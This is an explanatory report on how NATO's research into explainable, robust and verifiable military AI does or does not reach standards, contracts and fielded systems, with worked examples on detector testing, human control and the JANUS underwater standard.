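# From NATO's trustworthy-AI research to fielded alliance systems

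## NATO's research, buying and standards bodies, and what counts as transition

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. Its headquarters and its members' armed forces increasingly use machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) for tasks such as identifying objects in images, watching the seabed for suspicious activity and helping staff officers plan. NATO's research network has studied for years how to make this software trustworthy. AI is trustworthy when there is evidence that it works as intended, that its users can understand it and that it stays under human direction. The research deals mainly with explainability (how far users can learn why a system gave a particular output), robustness (how well a system keeps its performance when inputs change, whether by accident or because an enemy altered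 them) and verification (showing by test, analysis or proof that a system meets its stated requirements).

A study of trustworthy AI makes no difference to a soldier or a staff officer until someone turns its result into a requirement, a test, a standard or a component of a system in service. Defence researchers call this transition. Transition is hard to trace in NATO because separate bodies handle research, purchasing and standards, and most of the equipment belongs to none of them.

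### Who researches, who buys and who owns

NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) coordinates research but does not field systems. It is more a network than a laboratory. NATO's *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that the network has more than 5,000 researchers and carries out over 450 research activities a year. Most of these activities belong to a collaborative programme that the nations staff and fund. According to the programme's catalogue, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *CPoW 2024* (2024), at least four nations must back a proposed activity and a committee of national representatives must endorse it unanimously. Members of the STO's governing board then have two weeks to object. A research task group, the usual form for tackling a technical problem, works for three years at most. Activities end in technical reports, demonstrations or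 volumes of proceedings.

No step in that cycle requires a buyer to respond to the result. *NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO)*, on Belgium's defence research site dirs.be, assures prospective participants that every activity leads to published scientific literature, which does not guarantee that anyone will adopt the results. The STO's leaders know about the problem, and one line of effort in their strategy is to encourage demonstrations that ["reduce the gap between research and actual delivery of capabilities"]. The STO also has a maritime research centre at La Spezia in Italy, which works for paying customers and operates two research ships. According to NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* (2023), the centre turns concepts into prototypes for trials and military experiments. Its work is closer to naval use than a task group's report, but a prototype on trial is still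 some way from a system in service.

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys and runs the information systems that the allies share. The allies created it in 2012 by merging five older bodies, and NATO (2022) lists its duties as acquiring technology, designing and testing systems, and supplying communications for exercises and operations. NCIA awarded €1.27 billion in contracts in 2025, 37% more than in 2024 (*Annual Report 2025*). It provides its services to users at cost. According to its *Business* page, NCIA buys some ready-made commercial technology and holds international competitions for large, complex systems. Its purchases include Maven Smart System NATO, command software from the American company Palantir. Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's operations, now uses the software. As a buyer, NCIA can apply a research finding by writing a threshold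 into a contract and refusing a product that misses it.

The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) works with start-ups, at a much earlier stage. It runs competitions to solve military problems, gives the winners grants without taking a share in their companies, and introduces them to mentors, investors and military users, according to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025). Universities and research centres across the alliance serve as its test centres, where companies can have their technology evaluated and verified. A company may leave the programme with a better product and useful contacts but no military customer.

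Standards come from another set of bodies. Senior NATO committees commission groups to draft them, and the NATO Standardization Office coordinates and administers the work, according to NATO's *Standardization* (2022). The office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022) provides for two kinds of covering document. A standardization agreement (STANAG) records that nations agree to implement a standard, in whole or in part, so that their forces can work together. A standardization recommendation (STANREC) covers equipment standards that offer useful practice but do not affect interoperability, and no nation has to apply it.

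The choice between a recommendation and an agreement could matter a good deal for trustworthy AI. A method for testing an image detector in fog does not by itself connect one army's equipment with another's, so under these criteria it would more likely become a recommendation. A common format for exchanging test data might qualify for an agreement. The committees must also adopt suitable civilian standards wherever they can instead of writing their own, so a NATO finding could enter service through a civilian standard that doesn't mention the STO. Separately, the allies set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to put NATO's principles of responsible AI use into practice.

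A nation can ratify a binding agreement and still delay implementing it. Two of the six possible replies to a ratification request are to ratify now and implement later, with or without reservations. According to a NATO glossary quoted in the entry *standardimisleping* (2025) in Militerm, an Estonian database of defence terms, a country may ratify without implementing if it does not meet the prerequisites. NATO's own bodies, including NCIA, do not ratify agreements, but the NATO Standardization Office requires them to implement the standards relevant to them.

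Nearly all the forces and weapons belong to the 32 allies, though NATO itself owns a few assets, such as a fleet of radar surveillance aircraft. NATO estimates that the allies spent more than $1.4 trillion on core defence in 2025, at 2021 prices. NCIA's contracts for the year come to roughly a thousandth of that. A defence ministry can therefore adopt an STO finding without telling NATO headquarters, or ignore it even if the ministry's own scientists helped to write it.

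### Explainability, robustness and verification

People often mistake a claim about one of these properties for a claim about the others. To illustrate the difference, suppose an army has a detector that looks for vehicles in drone photographs. On 200 clear images, each showing one vehicle, it finds 190 vehicles (95%). On 200 images taken in fog, it finds 140 (70%).

The drop of 25 percentage points measures the detector's robustness to fog only. The same detector might cope well with snow, and it might fail completely when an enemy paints a roof with a pattern designed to confuse it. An enemy looks for a detector's weak points, so a good average across bad weather is poor evidence of resistance to deliberate attack.

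Suppose the software also shades the pixels that most influenced each decision. An analyst concludes from the shaded images that the detector relies heavily on the vehicle's shadow, which fog washes out. This is explainability, and it is useful because the analyst now knows when to distrust the output, but the detector still misses 30 vehicles in every 100. The explanation also needs its own test, because a shaded image can look convincing while misrepresenting what the model computed.

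Verification needs a specific requirement, such as that the detector finds at least 90% of vehicles in the listed conditions. If the list contains only clear daylight, the detector passes, and the army has verified a system that is not robust to fog. The same results would fail if the list included fog. The requirement should also apply to each condition separately. With a test set of 180 clear images and 20 foggy ones, the detector would make 171 plus 14 correct detections, or 92.5% overall, and a buyer who read only the total would accept the product.

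There is also the question of how much 200 images can show. A score from a sample is an estimate, and for a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent images the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the clear images:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.0154

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin. For the clear images the margin is about 3 percentage points, so the interval runs from 92% to 98%. For the foggy images it is about 6.4 points, and the interval runs from 63.6% to 76.4%. This approximation becomes less accurate near 100%, and a better formula, Wilson's, puts the clear-image interval at 91.0% to 97.3%. The clear-image interval is entirely above the 90% line and the foggy-image interval is entirely below it, so 200 images per condition are enough here.

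Two hundred images would not be enough for a detector that scored 92%. Its interval would run from about 88% to 96%, so the test would not show whether it met the 90% requirement. Raising the lower end to 90% at the same score would take about 700 images. These figures assume that the images are independent. Two hundred frames from one flight over one car park contain far less information than 200 frames from 200 flights, and the formula does not account for the difference.

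### Five levels of uptake

If an STO group discovered the fog problem and published it with a method for measuring the loss, a scale from 0 to 4 could record how far the finding had moved from research toward fielded systems.

| Uptake level | What has happened to the fog study | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| 0: published | The group has issued its report. Nobody outside research has acted on it. | The report |
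| 1: cited in policy | A NATO or national AI strategy refers to the study when it discusses bad weather. | The policy text, with a reference to the study |
| 2: written into a requirement or standard | A ministry's specification or a STANREC calls for the group's fog test. | The specification or standard, with wording that leads back to the study |
| 3: used in a system's test or design | Engineers run the fog test on a particular detector, or retrain it on foggy images because of the study. | A test plan, test report or design record for that detector |
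| 4: working in a fielded system | A unit relies on the retrained detector in its daily work. | An acceptance record or official account showing that the version in service has the change, or direct observation of it in use |

A fielded system is one that military staff or units use in their real work. Even realistic trials do not count. In June 2025, for example, NATO bodies, the United States and France deployed more than 60 uncrewed systems across the Baltic Sea in what NATO calls a three-week operational demonstration. A research finding used in one of those systems would have reached level 3 through that demonstration, but would need evidence of routine use to reach level 4.

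The link back to the study is usually the hardest thing to establish. A competent supplier might test a detector in fog without having heard of the STO. The army would then have a better detector, but the STO's finding would still be at level 0. It is also likely that some findings influence a design without leaving a record. One of the national experts who staff the STO's groups may go home and mention the fog result to a colleague who is designing a detector. The scale will miss some of this informal transfer, and there is no good way to estimate how much.

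A finding can skip levels. A national laboratory could use the fog study directly in a design, without any policy or standard in between. A finding that reaches level 4 may not stay there, because a later software update could remove the change.

Official documents tend to blur the gap between levels 2 and 3. When nations assess whether they have implemented an equipment standard, the NATO Standardization Office suggests that they ask whether it appears in national specifications and procurement programmes, and whether anyone has tested or certified equipment against it. Ratification does not establish any of these things. A STANAG ratified by every ally would put the fog study at level 2, and the study would stay there until a test record for an actual detector was found.

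Defence buyers already use a different scale, called technology readiness levels. NASA devised it in the 1970s, and it now runs from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. At level 6, they have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, and at level 9 the complete system has worked successfully in real operations. The scale measures maturity, but people sometimes take a high level as a sign that a system is trustworthy.

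The vehicle detector shows why that is a mistake. After a year of successful flights over a dry, clear region, it could reach readiness level 9 even if nobody had read the fog study, which would still be at uptake level 0. A level 9 rating does not include an error rate or a list of weather conditions, or require that users understand the output. The rating also applies to only one version of a system in one setting. If engineers retrain the detector, or the army moves it to a foggy coast, the old operating record may no longer describe how it behaves.

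### When the public record is silent

Public evidence about all this is partial. The STO's catalogue covers only the part of its programme that it can release. NATO marks each standard with the lowest classification that will protect its contents, and the NATO Standardization Office allows an unclassified cover on a classified standard, so an outsider may see that a standard exists without learning what it requires. Suppliers and buyers keep technical specifications and test reports confidential to protect commercial information. They also have a military reason, since an enemy who knew that an army's detector drops to 70% in fog could wait for fog to attack.

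Waiting for NATO to open more of its archives will not help much, because the more than 500,000 documents it has made public over 25 years are historical. The two shown in its annual report date from 1962 and 1965.

There is also less public evidence for higher levels of uptake. Research reports, policies and standards are often public, but the test plans, acceptance records and software configurations that would prove levels 3 and 4 rarely are. A count based only on public documents would therefore tend to understate the uptake that matters most.

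For these reasons, "no public record of use" and "not used" are different findings that need different evidence. Showing that a buyer did not use a study requires positive evidence, such as an audit that found nobody ran the test or a statement from an official in a position to know. A complete published specification with no fog test shows that the buyer did not ask for one, but the supplier may still have run one.

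Finding no public trace that a project used a study is some evidence that it didn't, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely use was to leave a trace. In an invented example, there is a 50% chance, before any search, that a project used the fog study. If use would leave a public trace eight times in ten, a thorough search that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 17%. If use would leave a trace only one time in ten, the same result lowers it to about 47%. Unclassified standards are probably closer to the first case, and test reports on a classified command system to the second.

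NCIA reports that in 2025 it "advanced compliance" with NATO's principles of responsible AI use, and that Maven Smart System NATO passed acceptance testing with its operators that July. The report includes neither the test criteria nor the results, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the testers drew on STO research.

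## What NATO's research groups produced, 2018 to 2025

A defence ministry has to do a good deal of work before it can put an STO paper or report into a contract, partly because the STO's mission does not oblige its panels to write requirements. NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* prints that mission at the front: to help position the science investments of NATO and its members so that they give the alliance an advantage in knowledge and technology. The STO does this by carrying out and promoting research, and by contributing to NATO's ability to "enable and influence" the development of military capabilities. It counts transition and field-testing as part of science and technology, and it expects its expert panels to keep in touch with military users.

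NATO STO's *NATO Chief Scientist Report* (2022) reviews the STO's own AI research from 2010 to 2021. It aims to give evidence-based advice, and a disclaimer states that it does not represent the official position of NATO or of any government. A ministry therefore could not cite it as alliance policy, and a supplier that ignored it would break no rule. Secrecy was not the obstacle to its use, because the review is unclassified and can be distributed to NATO, the government agencies of member nations and their contractors, the groups that write specifications and respond to them. The review is still at level 0 on the uptake scale because the STO wrote it about its own work.

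AI was one of many subjects in the research programme, including space, sensors, weapons, and command and control, according to NATO STO's *STO Highlights*. Two lines of the AI work, on robustness and human control, bear directly on trustworthiness.

### Robustness and accountability

*Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* won the Best Paper Award at IST-190, an STO symposium on AI, machine learning and big data in hybrid military operations. Hybrid warfare combines armed force with means such as cyberattacks, sabotage and disinformation. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, issued a report based on the paper.

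The paper ties robustness to availability and integrity, two qualities that armed forces already demand of their equipment. Availability means that a system works when its users need it, and integrity means that nobody has corrupted its data or outputs. The argument covers systems with and without sensors or effectors (weapons and other devices that act on the world), so it applies to a headquarters planning tool as well as an armed drone.

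A buyer who accepts this argument still needs a number to put in the specification. The simplest of several ways to compute one is to divide performance in bad conditions by performance in good ones. The vehicle detector described earlier found 95% of vehicles in clear images and 70% in fog, so it kept about 74% of its performance. A second detector that found 60% in clear images and 54% in fog would keep 90%. A buyer who relied on the ratio alone would choose the second detector as more robust, although it misses more vehicles in both conditions.

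For deliberate attacks, a common measure is the smallest change to the input that alters the output. A very simple detector shows how the measure works. Suppose that it reduces each patch of an image to three measurements between 0 and 1: the sharpness of the edges (*e*), the darkness of the shadow (*s*) and how closely the outline resembles a rectangle (*r*). It then computes a score:

score = 2*e* + 6*s* + 3*r* − 5

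The detector reports a vehicle whenever the score is above zero. For a patch with *e* = 0.8, *s* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.4, the score is 1.6 + 4.2 + 1.2 − 5 = 2, so the detector reports a vehicle.

To hide this vehicle, an enemy has to lower its score by 2 points. Lowering all three measurements by the same amount *d* lowers the score by 11*d*, so a drop of 2/11, or about 0.18, in each is enough. Changing the shadow alone requires a drop of 2/6, or about 0.33, which a net that breaks up the shadow might achieve. Changing either the edges or the outline alone is not enough, because blurring the edges completely removes only 1.6 points and disguising the outline completely removes 1.2.

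To rate the detector as a whole, testers set the largest change the enemy may make and count the vehicles the detector still finds. Suppose they test it on ten vehicles and it misses one without any attack. The smallest changes that hide the other nine are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.33.

| Largest change allowed to each measurement | Vehicles still found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
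| None | 9 |
| 0.06 | 7 |
| 0.10 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 3 |

A robustness score therefore means little unless the size and type of attack are given. This matters particularly in an alliance, where one country might test a detector with an attack size of 0.06 and another with 0.20. The first would report a score of 70% and the second 30%, and neither would have made a mistake. They could rely on each other's results only after agreeing to test with the same attack.

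Modern image detectors are usually neural networks with millions of adjustable values, and no short formula gives the smallest harmful change for them, so testers have to search for it. A search that succeeds at 0.20 proves that the smallest harmful change is no larger than 0.20, but a better search might find a smaller one, so these tests tend to overstate the detector's robustness. Mathematical verification instead proves that no change below a certain size can alter the output. If the smallest harmful change found for an image is 0.20 and the proof covers changes up to 0.05, nobody knows whether the detector would withstand a change of 0.10 to that image. A contract that sets 0.10 as the requirement therefore has to specify which kind of evidence the buyer will accept.

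*Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* also predicts that accountability will likely become a requirement. It says military decision-makers must be able to document how their system works, so that they can show why it recommended particular actions based on particular sensor readings. The paper warns that as systems become more complex, this documentation will approach a complexity beyond human understanding.

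Comparing the three-measurement detector with a neural network illustrates the warning. In the detector, the evidence for a vehicle adds up to 7 points, of which the shadow supplies 4.2, or 60%, and those figures fully account for the decision. A neural network might produce a million intermediate values for every frame of video. At two bytes per value and 30 frames a second, an hour's record would fill 216 gigabytes, which is more than any commander could read.

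A buyer could reduce the problem by asking for two things. The first is a record that lets investigators repeat the computation. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, the supplier needs to keep only the sensor data, the settings and the exact software version. The second is an explanation that a commander can understand and that testers have checked against what the model actually does. Storage is cheap, and keeping the record mostly takes discipline. The explanation is much harder to produce, and a contract that asks only for "accountability" lets the supplier meet its terms with the record alone.

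The award and the NLR report show that other researchers valued the paper, but not whether any buyer acted on it.

### Human control

The human-control work starts from a disagreement about what "meaningful human control" over AI requires in practice. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, which summarises a NATO press release, describes this disagreement alongside a broad consensus that future battlefields will need such control. The phrase usually means that a person's control should have a real effect on what a system does, so someone who approves every recommendation without time to read it does not have control in this sense.

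The STO research group HFM-330 studied human control for four years, a year longer than the normal limit for a task group. The STO published the group's report in December 2025 and released it on 14 January 2026, as GovCon Exec (2026) reported. The group concluded that human control depends on the people, the technology and the organisation together, rather than being a simple attribute that a system either has or lacks, and that it requires action at different phases of a system's life.

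The report sorts control by when people exercise it, who exercises it and what they act on. One of its scenarios involves an armed ground robot in a tunnel. Radio signals travel badly underground, so an operator steering the robot in real time may lose contact with it at the first bend. Much of the control therefore has to come beforehand, for instance through limits on where the robot may go and what it may fire at. Several people may share control. A commander approves the mission, an engineer sets the confidence level at which the robot reports a target, and the operator decides whether to send it in. Control can be direct, as when the operator stops the robot, or indirect, as when the engineer's settings shape what it does later.

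This broader view usefully corrects the common demand for "a human in the loop". A specification could require a person to press a button before every shot, but the army could still have very little control if nobody had checked the settings that determine what that person sees. The drawback is that a buyer can no longer test for control by checking whether a person has to press a button.

HFM-330 identified 17 candidate methods for ensuring control, ranging from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness (how well operators understand what is going on around them) and training for organisations. To show how the methods relate, the group drew up what it calls a holistic "bowtie" model, which connects the individual, the system, the organisation and society. Measures of awareness, for example, deal mainly with the individual, and training programmes with the organisation. The model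 makes it easier to see that one may fail without support from the other. An operator who scores well in a quiet laboratory can still lose track of events when a short-staffed unit assigns them three robots to supervise.

The group stressed that no solution suits every case, and it recommended a people-centred design process that involves stakeholders from the early stages. It hoped the 17 methods would become a basis for further research into practical solutions, which implies that the list does not offer procurement officers finished tests.

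The measures of situational awareness are probably the closest to being usable as procurement requirements. One established technique is to pause a simulation without warning, hide the screen and ask operators where the vehicles were, which way they were moving and what the system was about to do. To use it this way, a buyer would have to choose the questions, the workload and the pass mark. The buyer would also need evidence that operators who pass are better at stopping the system when it goes wrong, since an operator may understand a mistake but have no time to correct it.

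Trials may also have too few operators to give a precise result. Suppose a ministry wants at least 80% of its operators to reach the pass mark, and 9 of the 12 in a trial do so. That is 75%, but Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 91%, so the true figure could be well below the requirement or comfortably above it. An army that can collect 700 images of vehicles in a few weeks may struggle to release even 50 trained operators for a trial.

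Other STO work shows the same gap. In its summary of HFM-377, a symposium on human control in information warfare, NATO STO called for "robust evaluation metrics" for meaningful human control and more research on how people and AI interact. It also warned that human factors could again be the first thing sacrificed for speed. The call for metrics suggests that researchers did not yet have a set they trusted, so STO probably had no standard test of human control to offer buyers. Unfinished research was therefore part of what held back transition in this field.

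At least one national laboratory did take up HFM-330's ideas. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper for the same symposium from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, builds on the group's four years of work. It observes that the form of human involvement and the reason for it vary from one use to another. A person may be involved to improve performance, make the system more resilient, keep it safe, keep it lawful or honour an ethical commitment.

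These reasons can call for different designs. A person included to improve performance should perhaps be left out of tasks that the machine does better alone, but a person included for legal reasons has to stay even if the machine is more accurate. If a specification requires human involvement without giving the reason, the supplier has to guess which design the buyer wants.

The British paper is evidence that the findings moved from an alliance group into national research, one of the likelier routes into equipment, but it does not raise them above level 0. Nordic Defence Sector mentions no system on which anyone has used the 17 methods in its account of the HFM-330 report, which is weak evidence that no one has used them. The report came out less than a year before December 2026, and major defence purchases usually take much longer.

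### Test data

A dataset is more immediately useful to a buyer than a list of methods, because engineers can run a product on it. One STO group shared a dataset called SAMPLE, for recognizing targets in synthetic aperture radar images. This radar, usually carried on an aircraft, combines many echoes collected along its path into a detailed picture, even at night and through cloud.

Such images are expensive to collect because they require radar flights. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* notes that the leading research dataset, MSTAR, was already more than 20 years old, and expects new measured datasets to be rare. Developers therefore simulate images by computing how a radar pulse would interact with a computer model of a target, and train their software on the results.

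Software trained on simulated images may learn the quirks of the simulator. SAMPLE pairs simulated images with measured ones, so developers can check for this. In an invented example, if a recogniser trained on simulated images identifies 98% of simulated targets but only 80% of measured ones, the 18-point difference is an estimate of how much the simulation has failed to capture. A buyer could fairly easily write such a comparison into a contract.

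A shared research dataset would not be enough for acceptance testing. A supplier who has the dataset can train on it, and the product may then pass because it was trained on the test images. The buyer needs a second set of images that the supplier has never had. Those images should also match the targets, terrain and radar that the army expects, which a shared research dataset is unlikely to do. The buyer would therefore have to pay to fly the radar again.

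### From a finding to a contract clause

A procurement officer needs a threshold, a list of operating conditions, test data and a rule about what evidence will count. Research seldom supplies all four together. The invented clauses below show how specific each would have to be.

| | Robustness of a vehicle detector | Human control of a ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Finds at least 85% of vehicles under an attack of size 0.10 | Operators stop at least 90% of wrong actions within 20 seconds |
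| Operating conditions | Clear air, fog and snow, each scored separately, from 100 to 300 metres | One operator with two robots, at night, with radio gaps of up to 30 seconds |
| Test data | 700 images per condition, from separate flights, unseen by the supplier | 60 scripted incidents, unseen by the supplier and the operators |
| Acceptance evidence | An independent laboratory's report on the exact software version, with the attack method | Recordings of trials with serving operators, with results for each type of incident |

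The clause for the ground robot contains a conflict. If the radio can fail for 30 seconds, an operator cannot always stop the robot within 20 seconds. The buyer would have to require the robot to stop on its own when it loses the link, or accept a slower response. People notice such conflicts only when they write the conditions and the threshold side by side, and a general report on human control gives them no reason to do that.

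Research groups could supply large parts of such clauses. They are well placed to design the attack, work out how many images a test needs and script the incidents. They are less well placed to set the threshold, which depends on what the buyer wants to do with the system.

Engineers can make the three-measurement detector more robust without any new research by changing the constant in its formula from −5 to −4. The vehicle that scored 2 would then score 3, and an enemy would have to lower every measurement by 3/11, or about 0.27, to hide it. But every empty patch that used to score between −1 and 0 would now set off a false alarm. If the detector examines 10,000 empty patches an hour and 2% of them fall in that range, it would produce 200 more false alarms an hour. At 15 seconds each, an analyst would spend 50 minutes of every hour on them.

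An army hunting for a single missile launcher might accept that trade-off, while a unit with one analyst and several drones could not. STO groups cannot make this choice for buyers, so a report without thresholds is not necessarily a poor one. However, many buyers could use the same test methods, and it would be wasteful for 32 ministries to devise them separately. One STO group, SET-269, went as far as drafting a recommendation.

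## Attempts to turn findings into standards and certification, 2021 to 2026

NATO could save its members from devising separate test methods for AI by certifying systems against a common set of checks or by publishing a method as a STANAG or a STANREC. It began work on certification in 2023. Its standardization process is much older, and at least one product of the STO's research has gone through it.

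### The certification standard due in 2023

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. The strategy committed NATO and the allies to six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle requires each application to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested for safety, security and robustness throughout its life, including through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". The explainability principle calls for applications to be appropriately understandable, with checks by NATO, the nations or both.

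Because of the "and/or", no particular body had to run a particular test. An army with the vehicle detector described earlier would have to test it for its intended use, but the strategy doesn't specify the number of test images, the density of fog or the passing score. The strategy also recommends security certification requirements for AI, including audits that stress-test a system against interference. These audits resemble the STO's robustness research on deliberate attacks, but the strategy cites no STO study. According to NATO, the principles came from the allies' own approaches and from work in international forums.

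The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB), which ministers approved in October 2022, was given the job of working out the detail. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. NATO's founding summary lists a responsible-AI certification standard among the board's key deliverables. The board, whose members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts, met on 7 February 2023 to start writing the standard. NATO (2023) announced that the standard would be complete by the end of that year and would turn the principles into concrete checks, notably on governability, traceability and reliability.

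The board planned a process standard, which checks how a team builds and manages a system. For the vehicle detector, assessors might ask whether the team had listed the weather it expected, tested in each condition, recorded the results and made someone responsible for them. A team that had done this and documented that its detector missed 30% of vehicles in fog could still pass. The same detector would fail a product standard that set a minimum score, such as detecting 90% of vehicles in every listed condition.

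The choice was reasonable because NATO was then piloting AI in cyber defence, climate change and imagery analysis, and no single score makes sense for all of those. But the kind of result that STO groups produce is less useful for a process standard, which can require a team to test for robustness without specifying the attack. In the earlier example, the same detector could score 70% or 30% depending on the size of the attack.

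Under the founding summary, NATO's own bodies, including NCIA, would have to comply with the standard "once issued", while the allies could choose whether to use it. Since the allies own nearly all the forces and weapons, even a finished standard would have been optional for most military purchases. In the meantime, the leaders of NATO's own AI projects were to assess periodically whether they were following the principles. Self-assessment takes few resources and can catch honest oversights, but the people judging the system are also the ones who want it to go ahead. The allies added that the board must not create unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly.

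There is no public record that the board finished the standard. Five months after the deadline, Nguyen (2024), an adviser on data and AI at NATO headquarters, described the board's role in the slides *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*. The slides present translating the principles into standards, assessments and toolkits as one of the board's aims, but show no completed example. Their list of NATO's policy milestones for 2023 does not include the certification standard.

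Later evidence also suggests that the board did not issue the standard in the form it announced. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of work on the standard in February 2023 but not its completion. This omission is fairly strong evidence because the timeline includes much smaller events, such as the launch of a web portal for a competition, and because NATO also intended the standard for industry, so it would have had to share it with companies. The omission is weaker evidence about internal documents. NATO staff may have an assessment guide or a draft that they use on their own projects, and NCIA's reported progress in complying with the principles in 2025 may be based on such a document.

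There is also no public sign that STO work shaped the draft. The board planned to draw on project experience, contributions from NATO bodies and good practice elsewhere. The STO is a NATO body, so its researchers may have contributed, but the founding summary does not name it. On the public evidence, the certification effort has not moved any STO finding above level 0 and sets no binding requirements for any purchase.

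### A shared testing network

NATO (2024) released a revised AI strategy on 10 July 2024, a little over six months after the certification deadline. The strategy calls for the main elements of an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, using the test centres affiliated with DIANA. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) called this much more detailed and directive than the 2021 strategy's brief suggestions about testing.

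The revised strategy is more detailed, but much of the detail is about what NATO had yet to find out. NATO acknowledges that it needs to better understand which testing services, skilled testers and certification bodies exist, so that it can develop a baseline recommendation of best practices for testing and certifying AI. The allies had expected a certification standard by the end of 2023, but in mid-2024 they were still planning the groundwork for a recommendation. The strategy mentions DIANA, the NATO Innovation Fund and a NATO programme of civilian science grants, but not the STO, although the STO had researched the subject for years.

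Some testing has begun since then. In June 2025 Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden signed a letter of intent to set up a network of NATO Innovation Ranges, where armed forces and companies can test new equipment. The range in Latvia, which specializes in uncrewed systems, launched its first test campaign in March 2026. In its plan for adopting technology faster, endorsed in June 2025, NATO also promised to create "NATO standards of approval that build trust" in new products. In July 2026 the allies announced a marketplace for counter-drone systems that NATO has tested.

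These labels could become a certification scheme in practice, because a busy buyer may well accept "NATO-tested" without checking further. Whether they bring any trustworthy-AI research into service depends on what the tests require. A counter-drone system could earn the label by hitting its targets on a clear day over a Latvian field. NATO's published account gives neither the criteria nor the results, so it does not show whether the testers used an STO method.

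Policy language has meanwhile become looser. In 2021 the allies promised that AI would be "in accordance with" the principles. In the Alliance Digital Strategy, published in January 2026, they committed to promoting and accelerating the wide use of AI "with consideration for" the principles (NATO, 2026). The strategy's examples of how to measure progress include the gain in operational effectiveness from AI, but none covers error rates, robustness or compliance with the principles. NATO plans to define further indicators.

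AI systems on NATO networks already need one binding approval, called security accreditation. A designated authority must certify that a system meets NATO's security requirements before it is deployed on infrastructure the alliance controls. *Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements* (2026), a report from Mykolas Romeris University in Lithuania, contrasts this with the European Union's approach of checking products before they go on the market. NATO's publicly known requirements include encryption, access control, staff clearances and the reporting of cyber incidents. Equipment that handles secrets may also need protection against eavesdropping on its stray electromagnetic signals.

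Accreditation protects a system and its data from intruders, but the known requirements do not test whether its output is correct. An image detector could meet them all and still miss vehicles in fog. However, MRU found that the main governing documents were classified or restricted, so outsiders cannot rule out that they contain AI-specific tests. Accreditation does show that NATO can refuse to connect a system that lacks the right certificate.

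### How a finding becomes a standard

A NATO standard starts with a proposal that identifies a need. For the fog study, a nation might point out that two armies test their detectors in different ways and cannot compare results. If the responsible senior committee or its delegated body agrees, it approves a standardization task, which sets out the work and assigns it to a group of national experts. The group drafts the standard and circulates it for comment.

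The drafters must also decide whether a STANAG or a STANREC should cover the standard. A STANREC may list NATO or non-NATO standards, according to the Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO*. NATO asks the nations to ratify a STANAG, and once enough have agreed, the NATO Standardization Office promulgates (formally issues) it. Each nation then has to put the standard into its own regulations, specifications or training. *AAP-03, Edition K, Version 2*, the NATO directive that governs this process, instructs drafters of a standard covered by a STANAG to pay particular attention to the guidance on implementation.

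A research group can write a proposal and supply a draft, but the committee decides whether to take up the task and the nations decide whether to use the result. An STO task group may well have disbanded before the first nation ratifies it.

Some NATO research has nevertheless become a standard, including JANUS, a digital language for underwater communication. Radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so submarines and underwater robots send data as sound, using acoustic modems. Before JANUS, these modems had no common digital format, so those from different makers generally could not exchange data. The STO's maritime research centre at La Spezia designed JANUS as a simple format that all of them could use.

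NATO promulgated the JANUS underwater communication protocol as STANAG 4748 on 24 March 2017, with the recognition of all the NATO allies. Ocean News' *JANUS Underwater Communication Protocol Becomes a NATO Standard* dates the start of the work to about ten years before ratification, or roughly 2007. *The JANUS Underwater Communications Standard* (Potter, Alves and colleagues, 2014) reported six years of design and testing and noted that JANUS was then on its way to becoming a NATO standard. Development and standardization therefore took nine or ten years, including about three after the 2014 paper.

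The NATO agreement *Digital Underwater Signalling Standard for Network Node Discovery & Interoperability* (2017) has a narrow purpose. It lets military and civilian systems find each other underwater and exchange data, and it keeps their signals from interfering with the analogue underwater telephones covered by an older agreement. Testers can check whether a modem conforms by putting it in the water with another one.

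JANUS was in use within about two and a half years. In September 2019 a naval exercise off Portugal used it to network a range of surface and underwater craft, according to Rands in *NATO exercise explores unmanned and underwater connectivity*. That November the research centre brought together seven companies from Italy, Germany and the United States, most of them modem makers, to work on making their products communicate with each other. The Italian Navy supported the event and one of NATO's two strategic commands paid for it, Earthzine reported.

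JANUS reached level 2 on the uptake scale with the agreement in 2017 and level 3 with the exercise in 2019. An exercise is still a trial, so level 4 would require evidence that a navy uses JANUS in its daily work. The link to the research is unusually clear because the STO's centre designed the format and the agreement standardizes it by name.

JANUS also had advantages that few STO studies share. The permanent centre behind it had its own staff and ships and could support the project for a decade. JANUS had no established digital rival, and each company that adopted it made it more useful to the others.

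The draft recommendation on ship infrared signatures by the STO group SET-269 is in some ways a closer parallel to AI testing. A ship's infrared signature is the heat pattern that lets a missile or camera distinguish it from the sea. The pattern changes with the sun, the air temperature, the engines and the angle of view, so a measurement means little without a record of the conditions, and the same is true of a detector's score. Ships can sail together without similar signatures, so a recommendation is a more natural choice than an agreement.

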